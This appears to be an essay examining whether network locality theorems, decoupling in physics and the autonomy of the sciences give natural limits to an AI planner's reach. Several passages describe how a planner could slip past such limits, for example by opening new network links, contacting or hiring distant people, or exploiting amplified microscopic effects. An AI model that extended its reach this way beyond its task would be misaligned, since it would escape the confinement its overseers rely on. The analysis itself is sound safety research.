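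The length of a step matters as much as γ. If a planner values a reward a year away half as much as one today, and influence takes a month to cross a link, the planner's bound falls to 1 per cent about 80 links away. If influence takes a day, that distance is about 2,400 links. Faster communication enlarges a planner's domain even if its goal and yearly discount rate stay the same.

This bound does not depend on coupling strength, Simon's ε. However strong the links are, the agent can ignore distant nodes because their effects arrive too late to matter much. The boundary comes from how heavily the planner discounts the future and how fast influence spreads, so it is not a natural boundary in Simon's sense.

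The theorem also protects the planner's reward better than it protects other people. The same proof limits the planner's effect on a stranger more than 50 links away, but it uses the stranger's discount factor instead of the planner's. If the planner has γ = 0.9, it loses at most 0.5 per cent by ignoring the stranger. If the stranger has γ = 0.99, the theorem allows the planner's actions to change the stranger's value by up to 60 per cent of its maximum. A short-sighted planner can therefore cause slow, distant harm that has no effect on its own choices.

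### Without discounting, the links must be weak

Some planners do not discount future rewards. The operator of a communication network, for instance, usually cares about average performance over the long run. *Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked Systems with Average Reward* (Qu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) shows that the exponential decay of influence with distance can then fail. Its model can encode puzzles such as graph colouring, where each node must be given a different colour from its neighbours. A choice at one end of the network can then restrict the choices at the other end. Graph colouring is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a method that solves every case quickly.

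Limits on interaction strength can take the place of discounting. Let C_ij be the largest change that a different current state of agent j could make to the probabilities of agent i's next state, on a scale from 0 to 1. For an agent's influence on itself, C_ii, the measure also covers changes in its own action. If these strengths add up to at most ρ for every agent i, so that

Σ_j C_ij ≤ ρ < 1

then exponential decay holds with rate ρ and c = r/(1 − ρ). A disturbance loses strength at each step, so little of it is left by the time it has crossed many links.

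This condition is much closer to near-decomposability. It limits the total influence on each agent, not just the strength of each link, for the same reason as in the building with 101 rooms. On a grid, each agent has five influences on it, four from its neighbours and one from itself. If each has strength 0.18, they sum to 0.9 and the guarantee holds. One more neighbour with the same influence raises the sum to 1.08, and the guarantee no longer holds.

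When both conditions hold, the rate of decay is ργ. With γ = 0.99 and ρ = 0.9, the bound at κ = 50 falls from 60 per cent of the maximum value to about 0.03 per cent. This is the best support these papers give to the hope for natural confinement, because it means that even a planner with a long horizon has almost nothing to gain from considering distant nodes, provided the network is fixed and its interactions are weak enough.

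Real systems will often fail the condition. An agent whose action reliably determines its own next state has C_ii = 1, which breaks the limit even before its neighbours' influence is added. The same is true of a computer's memory, which also fell outside Bousquet and Slotine's theorem. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and Qu and colleagues found in numerical tests that decay held for many randomly generated networks. But people design computers and organizations to keep records and carry out instructions, so random networks are weak evidence about the places where an AI would work.

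### What planners lose by staying local

These theorems assume localized policies and don't establish whether a policy with a wider view would do much better. If it would, a planner has a reason to look further even though distant changes hardly affect the value of its current policy. *Global Convergence of Localized Policy Iteration in Networked Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2022) gives the first bounds for such networks on the performance gap between the best centralized policy, in which every agent sees the whole network, and policies in which each agent sees only the states within κ links.

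The gap shrinks polynomially as κ grows, which is a weaker guarantee than exponential decay. Under exponential decay, each extra link cuts the bound by a fixed percentage, whereas if a gap shrinks like 1/κ, an agent has to look ten times as far to reduce it to a tenth. The result also relies on entropy regularization, a bonus for choosing actions at random. If the bonus is large enough, the best policy is close to pure chance, so distant information can improve it very little. The theorem is therefore less informative about a planner that pursues reward alone.

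Later work suggests that a planner's domain can be smaller than its neighbourhood. In *Causality Meets Locality* (Liang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), each agent learns which nearby variables affect its reward, directly or through other variables, and ignores the rest. The error is at most 2rγ^(κ+1)/(1 − γ), twice the original bound. A traffic light might need to know the length of a neighbouring queue, but not everything else about that road. The agents can adapt to a new environment from a few trial runs, but only if the same variables affect one another there. *Scalable spectral representations for multi-agent reinforcement learning in network MDPs* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) extends the original work to quantities that vary continuously. One of its test cases is heating control in a building with several zones, which is close to Simon's example.

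Staying local can also be costly when several agents have to coordinate. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL*, illustrate this with two agents that share a reward and each choose a or b. They get 2 if both choose a, 1 if both choose b, and nothing if they differ. If p and q are their probabilities of choosing a, the expected reward is

J = 1 − p − q + 3pq

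When q is below 1/3, the first agent gains by choosing a less often, and the same is true of the second agent when the first is below 1/3. Two agents that both start below 1/3 and each improve their own policy step by step will therefore end up choosing b and earning 1. A single planner that controlled both agents would choose a for both and earn 2. Both agents can see everything, so the loss comes entirely from deciding separately.

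In the second example, the loss comes from hidden information, because one agent chooses left or right without seeing the state that its choices affect. If it chooses each half the time, it earns 2/3 on average, and the learning signal is zero because the effects in different hidden states cancel out. Choosing left a quarter of the time would earn 10/13, which is 4/39 more. This failure is less serious than it looks, since an even split is the agent's worst policy. A learner that started anywhere else would move away from it and approach a reward of 1.

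Zhang and colleagues show that a strong enough entropy bonus guarantees convergence to the policy that maximizes reward plus the bonus, rather than reward alone. In the game with a and b, the smallest bonus that gives the objective a single dome-shaped peak makes each agent choose a about 91 per cent of the time. Their average reward is then about 1.66, so they avoid the trap but fall short of 2. Zhang and colleagues describe the bonus as a remedy but not a universal fix.

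Its simulations are more encouraging for confinement. In a chain of machines that needed maintenance, agents that learned from neighbours one link away scored about 0.68 per step. Agents that learned from neighbours up to three links away did worse when they had little capacity to represent what they saw, and about equally well when they had more. A wider view had no benefit in that system, but joint control does help in others, such as the coordination game, so whether a planner loses by staying local depends on the task.

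### When the planner can open a new link

All these guarantees require that influence travel only along the links in the model. The basic model assumes a fixed network and local policies. An AI agent with internet access can break both assumptions through ordinary actions. Connecting a wire or getting a login to a distant machine adds a link to the network. If the agent messages a stranger or hires a contractor, someone far away begins to act on information from the agent, so that person's policy is no longer local.

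One new link can make a distant machine matter much more to a planner. If γ = 0.9 and the machine is 51 links away, nothing at that distance can change the planner's value by more than 0.5 per cent of the maximum. If the planner then connects directly to the machine, the bound rises to 90 per cent for the machine and 81 per cent for the machine's own neighbours, which are now two links away. The planner has changed the system that the theorem describes, like the occupant who opens a door in Simon's building.

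Qu and colleagues report that a weaker form of decay still holds when a network's links are redrawn at random at every step, provided that the probability of a link falls exponentially with distance. They leave open the case in which the links can be chosen arbitrarily. A planner that opens links for its own purposes falls under that open case, and it could choose long links more often than they would occur by chance. Whether strong optimization would favour such links depends on how the planner searches.

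One possible repair is to draw a link wherever any agent could open one. The theorem then holds again, because opening a connection is an action within the model. But for a planner that can write to almost anyone, nearly every node is then one link away, so the neighbourhood for κ = 1 is almost the whole world. Qu and colleagues note that in a dense or complete network the local structure becomes degenerate and their method loses its advantage.

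## How far do the scales of physics decouple?

In physics, decoupling means that low-energy behaviour is nearly independent of the details of high-energy behaviour. An agent with an internet connection can connect directly to a distant machine, but it cannot make undiscovered heavy particles matter to the design of an enzyme by sending a message or logging in. Decoupling is the strongest case for natural boundaries, because physicists can calculate how much influence crosses from one scale to the other.

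In quantum physics, probing a distance ten times shorter takes about ten times as much energy. Physicists measure energies and particle masses in the same unit, the electronvolt (eV). Chemical bonds involve a few eV and radioactive decays around a million (1 MeV), while a proton's mass is about a billion (1 GeV). The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) has collided protons at more than ten trillion eV (10 TeV).

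### How to leave out the heavy particles

An effective field theory describes particles and forces, and physicists trust it only up to a chosen energy. Castellani (2000) explains in *Reductionism, Emergence, and Effective Field Theories* that physicists now regard even the Standard Model, their best theory of particles, as the low-energy limit of some deeper theory.

To derive a simpler theory from a deeper one, a physicist first chooses the energy E of the processes she wants to describe. She then drops every particle whose mass M is much greater than E, because processes at that energy cannot produce it. The dropped particles still have indirect effects, since in quantum theory they can appear briefly even when there is too little energy to make lasting ones. She absorbs most of these effects into the constants of the simpler theory, such as the masses and charges of the light particles,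 by adjusting those constants until both theories give the same results just below M. The remaining effects appear as a series of extra terms in powers of E/M, and she keeps as many as she needs for the accuracy she wants.

Crowther (2014), in *Appearing Out of Nowhere*, gives the rule for the size of each term. It contributes roughly

a (E/M)^(d − 4)

where a is a pure number and d is the term's dimension, which depends on the fields it contains. Only a few terms have a d of 4 or less. Infinitely many have a larger d, but those fade at low energies. If E is a hundredth of M, a term with d = 6 contributes about one part in 10,000, and a term with d = 8 about one part in 100 million.

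These estimates assume that a is close to 1. Williams (2018), in *Two Notions of Naturalness*, points out that they fail if a is something like ten billion, because the term with d = 8 would then contribute 100 instead of a hundred-millionth.

### Beta decay without the W boson

In beta decay, a neutron turns into a proton and emits an electron and an antineutrino. According to the Standard Model, a W boson carries the interaction. Its mass M_W is about 80.4 GeV, some 80,000 times the energy of a typical decay, so the W appears only for an instant. The strength of the interaction at energy E is proportional to

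g² / (M_W² − E²) = (g²/M_W²) × (1 + E²/M_W² + E⁴/M_W⁴ + …)

where g measures how strongly the W couples to other particles. The factor g²/M_W² doesn't depend on the energy, so a physicist can replace it with a single measured constant. Enrico Fermi's theory of the 1930s has such a constant and no W boson, and in it the particles simply meet at a point. Physicists used it for about fifty years before anyone detected a W.

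The next term, E²/M_W², is the largest correction from the W's structure. At 1 MeV it is (0.001/80.4)², or about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. It grows with the square of the energy:

| Energy of the process | First correction to Fermi's theory |
|---|---|
| 1 MeV (beta decay) | 0.000000015% |
| 1 GeV | 0.015% |
| 10 GeV | 1.5% |
| 40 GeV | 25% |
| 80 GeV | 99% |

Near 80 GeV the later terms are as large as the first, so the series is useless. Dijkstra (2018), in *Naturalness as a reasonable scientific principle in fundamental physics*, puts the limit of Fermi's theory at roughly 100 GeV. Above that, physicists have to include the W and the heavier Z.

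This boundary is more reliable than the wall between two rooms in Simon's building, where the error from ignoring the other room grew over time. The relative error in a decay rate does not change over time and increases only if the energy does.

However, a small term is negligible only when a larger one contributes to the same process. The factor g²/M_W² is tiny, but it accounts for all of free neutron decay, which would not happen without the W. Heavier particles might make other processes possible in the same way. In grand unified theories, which treat the forces of the Standard Model as aspects of a single force, very heavy particles can make protons decay. Kazama and Yao (1981), in *Decoupling, Effective Lagrangian, and Gauge Hierarchy in Spontaneously Broken Non-Abelian Gauge Theories*, note that these particles need masses of around 10¹⁴ or 10¹⁵ GeV for protons to last as long as they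 do. Someone looking for proton decay cannot drop the small term these particles produce, because no larger term contributes to the decay.

### The decoupling theorem and its conditions

Thomas Appelquist and James Carazzone proved a general result in 1975. At energies far below the heavy masses, the light particles behave as if the heavy ones did not exist, except that some constants have different values. Kazama and Yao write this as an equation, which in simplified form is

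Γ_full(p; g, m, M) = Z · Γ_light(p; g_eff, m_eff) + terms of order 1/M

Γ stands for the quantities from which physicists calculate the outcomes of collisions, and p for the momenta of the particles. The left side describes the full theory, with coupling g, light masses m and heavy masses M. The right side describes a theory of the light particles alone, with adjusted values g_eff and m_eff and a constant factor Z. The heavy particles matter only through a few constants, much as distant rooms in Simon's second proposition matter only through their average temperatures.

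Crowther lists three conditions:

- The full theory must be complete and renormalizable, which means that a finite number of measured constants is enough to make all its predictions finite.
- The light and heavy masses must be neatly separated.
- The energies must be small compared with the heavy masses.

Decoupling is more complicated in theories like the Standard Model, where particles get their masses from a background field. A particle's mass is proportional to gV, where g is its coupling and V is the strength of the field. If a particle is heavy because V is large, its effects should fade as usual, and Kazama and Yao prove this for a model with one large and one small V. But if it is heavy because g is large, it also interacts more strongly, which can cancel the suppression. Kazama and Yao expect no decoupling in that case, although the effects may still be hard to observe.

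This matters most for the Higgs boson, the particle associated with the background field. *Effect of heavy particles in low-energy light-particle processes* finds that the theorem does not always apply to such a particle. If the Higgs is light, heavy particles affect its behaviour even at low energies. A much heavier particle can therefore still be relevant, because the same cause can increase both its mass and its coupling.

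### Quasi-autonomous domains

Physicists get a tower of theories by repeating this procedure at the mass of each heavy particle. Each theory is valid up to the mass of the lightest particle it leaves out. Tian Yu Cao and Silvan Schweber argued in 1993 that the physical world itself consists of such layers, which they called "quasi-autonomous domains", each with its own basic entities. They also concluded that the tower never ends, that none of its theories is fundamental, and that the reductionist programme is an illusion.

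The strongest evidence for the layers is how little a low-energy theory depends on the physics beneath it. Crowther's example is superconductors, which conduct electricity without resistance. The standard theory ignores most interactions among the electrons, yet many of its predictions are accurate to within several per cent. Its prediction for the Josephson effect, in which a current flows between two superconductors, is accurate to parts per million. That prediction depends only on which symmetry the material breaks, so any theory with the same broken symmetry would make the same prediction.

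Critics mostly object to the larger conclusions. Castellani points out that the success of effective theories doesn't settle whether a final theory exists, because the next theory up might be another effective theory or something different. She adds that the rules for matching constants connect neighbouring layers precisely. In principle, physicists can derive the lower-energy theory from the higher-energy one, so the layers are no argument against reduction. Crowther accepts the quasi-autonomous layers but stays neutral about a final theory, since the method of effective theories may stop working at some energy.

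This part of the dispute makes little difference to a planner. Cao and Schweber stressed that physicists have to measure the constants of a lower-energy theory if they don't know the higher-energy one. A planner working at low energies therefore needs some measurements, but not the theory that would explain them.

Dijkstra raises a more serious objection, that the decoupling theorem is too weak to establish quasi-autonomous domains. The theorem lets physicists absorb the effects of heavy particles into constants, but those constants can still be extremely sensitive to the high-energy physics.

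### The stricter autonomy and the Higgs mass

Particle physicists call a theory natural if its low-energy behaviour does not depend delicately on its high-energy constants. The word has several other meanings, but Williams argues that this "autonomy of scales" is the best way to make sense of most of them. He distinguishes it from decoupling, writing that unnatural theories violate "the spirit, though not the letter" of the relationship between scales. The decoupling theorem does not limit how sensitive a low-energy quantity can be to the constants of the full theory, so naturalness requires more than effective field theory strictly justifies.

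Riccardo Barbieri and Gian Giudice proposed a measure of this sensitivity in 1988:

Δ = | (α/O) × (∂O/∂α) |

Here α is a high-energy constant and O is a quantity that physicists can observe at low energies. Δ is the percentage change in O for each 1 per cent change in α. Barbieri and Giudice called a theory natural if Δ stays below 10.

The Higgs boson's mass fails this test badly if the Standard Model holds up to very high energies. Its measured value is about 125 GeV. In the calculation, the square of the mass is the sum of a "bare" value, which nobody can measure separately, and a correction from the other particles. Branahl (2024), in *Deriving Ontological Statements from the Unnatural Higgs Mass*, gives the correction as

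Δm_H² = (Λ²/16π²) × (−6y_t² + (9/4)g² + (3/4)g′² + 6λ)

where Λ is the energy up to which the theory holds, and the other letters stand for the couplings of the top quark, the electroweak forces and the Higgs itself. With the measured couplings, the bracket comes to about −4, so the correction is about −2.6 per cent of Λ².

If the Standard Model holds up to 10¹⁸ GeV, the correction is about −2.6 × 10³⁴ GeV², while the measured squared mass is only 1.6 × 10⁴ GeV². The bare value has to cancel the correction to about 30 digits. Changing the bare value by one part in 10³⁰ would shift the squared Higgs mass by more than its measured value, so Δ is also about 10³⁰.

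The problem disappears if new particles appear at a low enough energy. With Λ at 1 TeV, the correction is about as large as the measured squared mass, so no fine cancellation is needed. With Λ at 10 TeV, the bare value already has to match the correction to better than 1 per cent. Many physicists therefore expected the LHC to find new particles, but it has not found the ones they predicted.

The expectation was reasonable before the LHC results. Williams notes that all the other couplings of the Standard Model are natural, apart from the cosmological constant (the energy of empty space). Similar reasoning led, or could have led, to correct predictions of the positron and of the charm quark's mass. A symmetry often explains why a parameter is insensitive to physics at much smaller scales. For example, the equations gain a symmetry if the electron's mass is zero, and this keeps corrections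 to the mass proportional to the mass itself. The Standard Model has no such symmetry for the Higgs mass.

Physicists and philosophers disagree about what to conclude. Some now call a value natural if it is common across a vast collection of universes, but Williams argues that this replaces the original idea with an unrelated statistical one. Branahl thinks the Higgs mass poses a pseudo-problem and that its sensitivity is a sign that the Higgs is truly fundamental. Profumo (2026), in *What Naturalness Measures*, accepts the autonomy argument for the Higgs but not for the cosmological constant. Estimates of that constant can exceed its observed value by about 120 orders of magnitude. However, the energy of empty space has physical effects only through gravity, whereas the decoupling theorem applies to particles on a fixed spacetime. Profumo also criticizes measures such as Δ because their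 values depend on which constants one treats as fundamental.

The failure of the stricter autonomy is a problem for anyone who wants to derive the Higgs mass, but it gives a planner nothing to exploit. A planner can use the measured Higgs mass without knowing which huge numbers cancelled to produce it, and it can't change those numbers because, as Branahl points out, the high-energy constants are immutable.

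### Decoupled laws and undecoupled states

A planner can, however, change where particular atoms are and what they are doing. Branahl reports Franklin's 2020 distinction between autonomy from microlaws and autonomy from microstates. Large-scale behaviour is autonomous from microlaws if it would be the same under different microscopic laws, and autonomous from microstates if it would be the same if the microscopic parts were arranged differently. The Higgs mass casts doubt on autonomy from microlaws at scales far from everyday life, but autonomy from microstates fails at scales much closer to it.

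Averaging usually keeps large-scale behaviour independent of molecular detail. A litre of air contains about 3 × 10²² molecules, and random variation changes that number by only about six parts in a trillion. The pressure on the walls does not depend on which molecule is where. But this independence holds only if nothing in the system amplifies the effect of a single molecule.

A Geiger counter amplifies a single radioactive decay into an audible click. An electron from the decay enters a tube of gas under high voltage and knocks other electrons loose from the gas atoms. The voltage accelerates those electrons until they free still more, producing a pulse strong enough to make the click. Someone could decide to cancel a flight if the counter clicks in the next minute, and then one nucleus would determine whether the passengers fly.

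The theory of beta decay is just as accurate in this case. It gives the rate of decay almost perfectly without including the W boson's structure, but it gives only a probability for each minute, and the flight depends on whether this nucleus decays in this particular minute. The state of the airport has therefore not decoupled from the state of the nucleus, even though the laws have decoupled from higher energies. The counter's power supply provides the energy for the large effect, so the decay doesn't have to. Engineers build many machines that amplify microscopic events in this way.

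The atmosphere naturally amplifies small differences. Dijkstra counts such chaotic behaviour as a clear exception, within classical physics, to the rule that scales separate. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz used a simplified mathematical model of a flow with motions of many sizes to calculate how errors in the smallest motions spread to larger ones. For values resembling those of the Earth's atmosphere, he found that motions the size of a cumulus cloud were predictable for about an hour, ordinary weather systems for a few days, and the largest motions for a few weeks.

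More detailed measurements would not extend these limits for long. Suppose an error takes a time T to spread from eddies of half a given size to eddies of the full size. In the kind of turbulence Lorenz assumed, small eddies turn over faster, so each halving of the size multiplies the time by about 0.63. Even an error that starts among infinitely small eddies then reaches the full size after

T + 0.63T + 0.40T + 0.25T + … ≈ 2.7T

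A forecast lasts about 2.4T if forecasters measure eddies down to a thirty-second of the full size, and just under 2.7T if they measure down to a thousandth. This limit exists only because the small eddies carry enough energy. If the energy fell off much faster towards small sizes, each step would take as long as the last, and finer measurements would keep extending the forecast. Lorenz's result came from a model, not observations of real storms, so its figures for the atmosphere are rough.

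The equations of airflow leave out individual molecules and represent their combined effects with a few constants, such as viscosity. This is the same kind of decoupling as in Fermi's theory, and it works very well. Yet two atmospheres that obey these equations and initially differ only by a gust in one garden can have different storms a few weeks later.

### What a planner can leave out

A planner can safely ignore unknown physics at high energies in nearly all practical tasks. For an AI that designs enzymes, the relevant energies are around 1 eV. An undiscovered particle with a mass of 1 TeV, acting through a term with d = 6, would change the chemistry by about one part in 10²⁴. More computing power wouldn't make that correction more useful. The exceptions are tasks that involve very high energies or look for processes that known physics forbids.

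Disputes over research money show how much physicists trust this boundary. In the 1980s, American particle physicists wanted to build the Superconducting Super Collider, estimated to cost $4.4 billion. Philip Anderson, who studied solids, opposed it. According to Castellani, he had argued since 1972 that the more particle physicists learned about fundamental laws, the less relevant those laws seemed to the rest of science. Congress cancelled the project in 1993.

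A planner cannot ignore a microscopic fact that something will amplify. One wrong letter in the DNA of a bacterium can ruin a batch of enzyme, because the cell copies the error each time it divides. A planner can exploit such a fact only to the extent that it can predict the amplification. Nobody can steer a storm by waving a hand, even if the wave would eventually change the weather, because nobody can calculate which wave leads to which storm. A planner therefore has no reason to prefer one wave to another. It can make use of editing a gene or pressing a switch because it knows the large effect in advance.

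Physics best supports boundaries between scales, but confining an AI's planning requires boundaries between tasks. An enzyme, a bank's computer and a laboratory technician all work at energies where the same effective theories apply, so decoupling gives the planner a reason to ignore quarks but not the technician or the bank. *Emergence* (McKenzie, 2025) connects the layers of nature with semi-autonomous scientific disciplines, so biology, psychology and economics may supply boundaries that physics does not.

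## Do the separate sciences show that the world is divided into domains?

An economist can do good work without knowing any chemistry, and a psychologist can ignore most of physics. Philosophers call this the autonomy of a science, meaning that scientists can state its laws without deriving them from a more basic science. If autonomy comes from weak coupling, a planner with an economic task has little reason to do any chemistry, and the divisions between university departments roughly follow natural boundaries.

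### Why economics is not a branch of physics

Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, gave the best-known argument for autonomy. The special sciences are all the sciences except basic physics. Many philosophers thought that every true theory in them would eventually reduce to physics, and Fodor took this to mean something precise. Suppose a special science has the law

S₁ → S₂

which means that situations of kind S₁ bring about situations of kind S₂. Reducing it requires a law of physics, P₁ → P₂, and two "bridge laws", S₁ ↔ P₁ and S₂ ↔ P₂, which pair each kind in the special science with a single physical kind.

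Fodor's example is Gresham's law, the economic rule that bad money drives out good. If two coins have the same face value but one contains more silver, people spend the poorer coin and hoard the better one. A bridge law would have to match "monetary exchange" to a physical kind. But monetary exchanges can involve strings of shell beads, dollar bills or signed cheques. A physical description of them all would be "wildly disjunctive", a long list of unrelated things joined by "or". It would also have to include every form of money people could ever use. Fodor thought such a list could match a kind in the laws of physics only by an enormous coincidence.

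He expected the same of psychology. Nervous systems may achieve the same psychological end in many neurological ways, and a machine might have the same psychology without neurons. Philosophers call kinds that can have different physical bases multiply realizable.

Fodor accepted token physicalism, the view that each event a science describes, such as a payment or a thought, is also a physical event. Each payment obeys the laws of physics, but physics has no category of payments. Fodor thought that special sciences such as economics exist because of how the world is put together, and not only because particles are too small to observe. His argument therefore looks like support for natural boundaries.

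Fodor's account of exceptions is less encouraging. If S₁ has many physical realizations, each needs its own physical law connecting it to some realization of S₂. If one realization has no such law, S₁ can occur without S₂. Fodor mentions lapses in behaviour that a physiologist can explain but that don't interest a psychologist. Someone who firmly intends to post a letter will usually post it, but not if she faints on the way. An exception like this is a cross-boundary coupling, because something that psychology leaves out has changed the outcome. Fodor thought we have to accept such exceptions. We could remove those in economics by splitting money into as many kinds as it has physical forms, but then economists would have no generalizations left to state.

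### Can such different things obey one law?

Jaegwon Kim, a philosopher of mind, objected in 1992 that this account undermines itself. If the realizations of a kind have nothing physical in common, we have little reason to expect them to behave alike. His example was jade, a name that covers two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. A geologist might measure the hardness of a thousand pieces of jade, get nearly the same result each time, and then learn that every piece was jadeite. Her results would not be evidence about nephrite, so they wouldn't support a law about jade in general. Kim argued that pain would be like jade if it had quite different physical bases in people and in other creatures. Psychology would then break up into several sciences, one for each kind of body, and each might reduce to the biology of its own subjects.

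Fodor replied in 1997 that jade is just a name for two minerals, whereas pain is a kind because of what it does. Whether such a kind supports laws is an empirical question, and scientists keep finding regularities that hold across very different materials. He admitted that he could not explain why these regularities hold. The title of Loewer's *Why is there anything except physics?* (2009) comes from a question Fodor asked in this reply.

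Different forms of money plausibly behave alike because people stop using any that do the job badly. But they behave alike only in the ways that people have selected for, and in other respects Kim's objection still has practical force. If a banker learned how fast customers can empty a bank when they had to queue at a counter, her estimate will be badly wrong once they can withdraw by phone. Economists call both of these withdrawals, but the physical difference between them changes what happens to the bank.

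In *The Multiple Realizability Argument Against Reductionism*, Sober (1999) criticizes Fodor's argument and separates two claims that are often grouped together as reductionism. The first is that physics can explain every individual event that a special science can explain, and the second is that physics can explain every law of the special sciences.

The claim about single occurrences is the important one for a planner, because a planner's goal is to bring about particular events. Suppose the goal is for a certain payment to go through. The planner could persuade the payer or change some magnetic states in the bank's computer. It does not need a physical law that covers all payments, since it only has to bring about this one. Multiple realizability can even help, because the more physical forms a payment can take, the more ways there are to make one.

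### The banknote in the square

Fodor assumed that physics holds everywhere, but Nancy Cartwright thinks it may not. In *Fundamentalism vs the Patchwork of Laws* (1994), she argued that different systems of laws may govern different domains, with no systematic relation between them. She developed the idea in *The Dappled World* (1999).

Cartwright's main example comes from the philosopher Otto Neurath. A thousand-dollar bill is blowing about St Stephen's Square, and somebody asks a physicist where it will land. Mechanics supplies the force of gravity on the bill but has no model of what this wind does to this piece of paper. An expert in fluid dynamics would first want to know whether the bill is flat or folded, crisp or crumpled. Cartwright accepts that with enough answers the expert might produce a workable model, but she doubts that this is possible in most real cases. She also regards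 fluid dynamics as a discipline of its own, not a branch of basic physics.

Most people assume that the wind must exert some force on the bill, and that F = ma then determines its path. Cartwright calls this assumption faith. The successes of mechanics show that it is true in the situations it can model, but she thinks they don't show that it can model every situation. She therefore reads F = ma as a conditional law: a body's acceleration equals the force on it divided by its mass, *if nothing else interferes*.

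On this account, physics works so well in technology because engineers build things to fit its models. They design an aeroplane so that known laws will describe it, but nobody designed the banknote that way. In her book, Cartwright calls an arrangement like the aeroplane a nomological machine. Its parts are stable and shielded well enough from outside influences that their repeated working produces regular behaviour, which people then write down as a law.

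Shielding can be a physical wall. Doctors can detect strokes with sensors that measure very small magnetic changes, but only if the hospital has a small metal room that blocks outside magnetism. In other cases the regularity depends on a match between parts. Pulses of light in an optical fibre tend to spread until they overlap, which could limit the fibre to tens or hundreds of megabits per second. Pulses of the right power, in a fibre of the right design, also change how the glass bends light, and this narrows them by just as much as they spread. They then keep their shape over great distances, and the fibre can carry many gigabits per second. By luck, the lasers and fibres available in 1980 suited each other. Without such a match the pulses spread, but someone who had only seen matched pairs might think that all good fibres carry stable pulses.

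### Does physics stop where the calculations do?

The lack of models is central to Cartwright's case. Lipton summarizes her argument in *The Reach of the Law*, writing that physicists have precise models for only a very limited range of situations, mostly in laboratories, despite trying to model others.

In *For Fundamentalism*, Hoefer replies that this standard is unreasonable, because it would require a complete quantum model of burning petrol to show that quantum mechanics holds inside a car engine. He thinks one can believe in universal laws without believing that anybody will ever derive chemistry or biology from them. He finds universal laws most plausible for gravity, because everything with mass or energy produces it and nothing can shield a process from it. His other example is the hydrogen atom. Physicists can exactly solve the Schrödinger equation, the basic equation of quantum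 mechanics, for hydrogen, and the solution matches the light it emits. A hydrogen atom in a living room seems much the same as one in a laboratory, so the simplest hypothesis is that the same laws govern both.

Hoefer defends laws that nobody has found yet. He thinks quantum mechanics is ultimately false, though close to the truth in some domains, and he concedes that Cartwright's view would be more accurate if physics were already finished. Lawrence Sklar goes further and defends today's particle theories as nearly true everywhere, which Hoefer thinks leaves Sklar open to important objections.

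In a response printed with Hoefer's chapter, Cartwright notes that hydrogen atoms in different places are subject to different influences. The simple hypothesis assumes that the theory's concepts can represent all these influences. She answers the suggestion that a really true theory would describe everything by saying that she has to judge from the world as she sees it, and that the patchwork is the wiser bet.

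The banknote example can't settle this dispute, since both sides expect the calculation to fail. Hoefer's side thinks the air contains far too many molecules to track, while Cartwright's thinks physics may lack the right concepts. Ruphy (2003), in *Is the World Really “Dappled”?*, adds that whether a system counts as a nomological machine depends on what one asks about it. For example, nobody can predict where the banknote will land, but on a calm evening anyone can predict that it will soon be on the ground.

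Both sides agree that the wind moves the bill, whether through forces, as Hoefer argues, or as a cause of motion that Newton's theory may not include, as Cartwright argues. A patchwork of laws therefore does not divide the world into isolated regions. Cartwright's laws need the condition "if nothing else interferes" because other things often interfere.

The dispute matters to a planner mainly because it affects how much a more capable system could predict. If Hoefer is right, the missing models reflect the limits of human minds and computers, and a better planner would have fewer gaps. If Cartwright is right, some gaps would remain however well the planner calculated with physics. But a planner doesn't always need to predict an outcome to bring it about. If it wants the bill in one corner of the square, it can put the bill in an envelope and pay somebody to carry it there, just as engineers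 build aeroplanes that their models fit.

### Laws for parts and laws for the whole

Ismael, in *Causal Content and Global Laws*, makes a stronger case that the world consists of separable parts. Philosophers usually treat the basic laws as rules that determine the state of the whole universe at one time from its state at another. Ismael argues that the rules for open subsystems, meaning parts of the world that outside influences can affect, are more basic.

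Her argument uses the idea of an intervention, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl made precise. To intervene on a variable is to set its value directly and cut it off from its usual causes. Ismael's example is a washing machine, and some invented numbers show how it works. Suppose fixed belts keep the drum speed A at exactly twice the pump speed B, and C is the percentage of water left in the clothes. Two formulas then fit every wash equally well:

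C = 100 − 0.1A

C = 100 − 0.2B

At A = 400 and B = 200, both formulas give 60 per cent. If a mechanic removes the pump's belt and leaves the drum running at 400, the first formula still gives 60 per cent, but the second gives 100. No one could have learned which formula was right from records of the assembled machine, however long, because A and B never varied separately, but the mechanic can find out by testing the parts.

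The same applies to the universe, which nobody can take apart or run again. A law for the whole gives the path the universe follows, but it may leave out what would happen if someone changed one part. Ismael considers the objection that a good physical theory already contains this information, because it permits every rearrangement of the parts. She answers that physicists know which rearrangements are possible only because they understand the parts.

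She also notes that experimenters can effectively shield a system from its surroundings, and that science would be impossible in a universe where they couldn't. The success of science is therefore good evidence that people can isolate many parts of the world, at least for the length of an experiment.

However, this kind of separability also makes it easier to plan across boundaries. An agent who knows how each component behaves can predict what will happen when it connects them in a new way. For example, engineers who understand steel and concrete can design a new kind of bridge and expect it to stand. Ismael describes how agents who control some parts of a system can use its regularities to reach distant goals.

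### Autonomy without isolation

A science can be autonomous even if events outside it have large effects on what it studies. Consider an invented drug that reduces the sick leave of a firm's employees. If d is the dose, y the number of sick days per employee in a year, and z the value of each employee's yearly output in pounds, then

y = 10 − d

z = 100 × (230 − y)

The second equation belongs to economics. It contains no chemistry and is equally accurate at every dose, so an economist can use it without knowing about the drug. But raising the dose from 0 to 5 raises output from £22,000 to £22,500. If a day's work were worth ten times as much, the drug's effect would also be ten times as large, and the equation would still contain no chemistry. Autonomy therefore places no upper limit on ε, the strength of the coupling. It requires the rule to stay the same when something outside changes,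 but it allows the quantities to change, which isolation would not.

Chemistry has had much larger economic effects than this. In 1887 three inventors in Glasgow patented a way of extracting gold from poor ore with cyanide. Most large economies then tied their money to gold. As the new process and new mines increased the gold supply, prices that had been falling for two decades began to rise. An economist could explain the rise by the quantity of money alone, without knowing what cyanide does to gold.

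A defender of natural boundaries could fairly answer that no special science would succeed if outside events constantly upset its predictions. A science with few exceptions is therefore some evidence of weak coupling, but only under the disturbances that usually occur. People seldom faint on the way to the letterbox, so psychologists can ignore fainting when they predict whether someone will post a letter. But somebody who wanted to stop a particular letter could cause the sender to faint.

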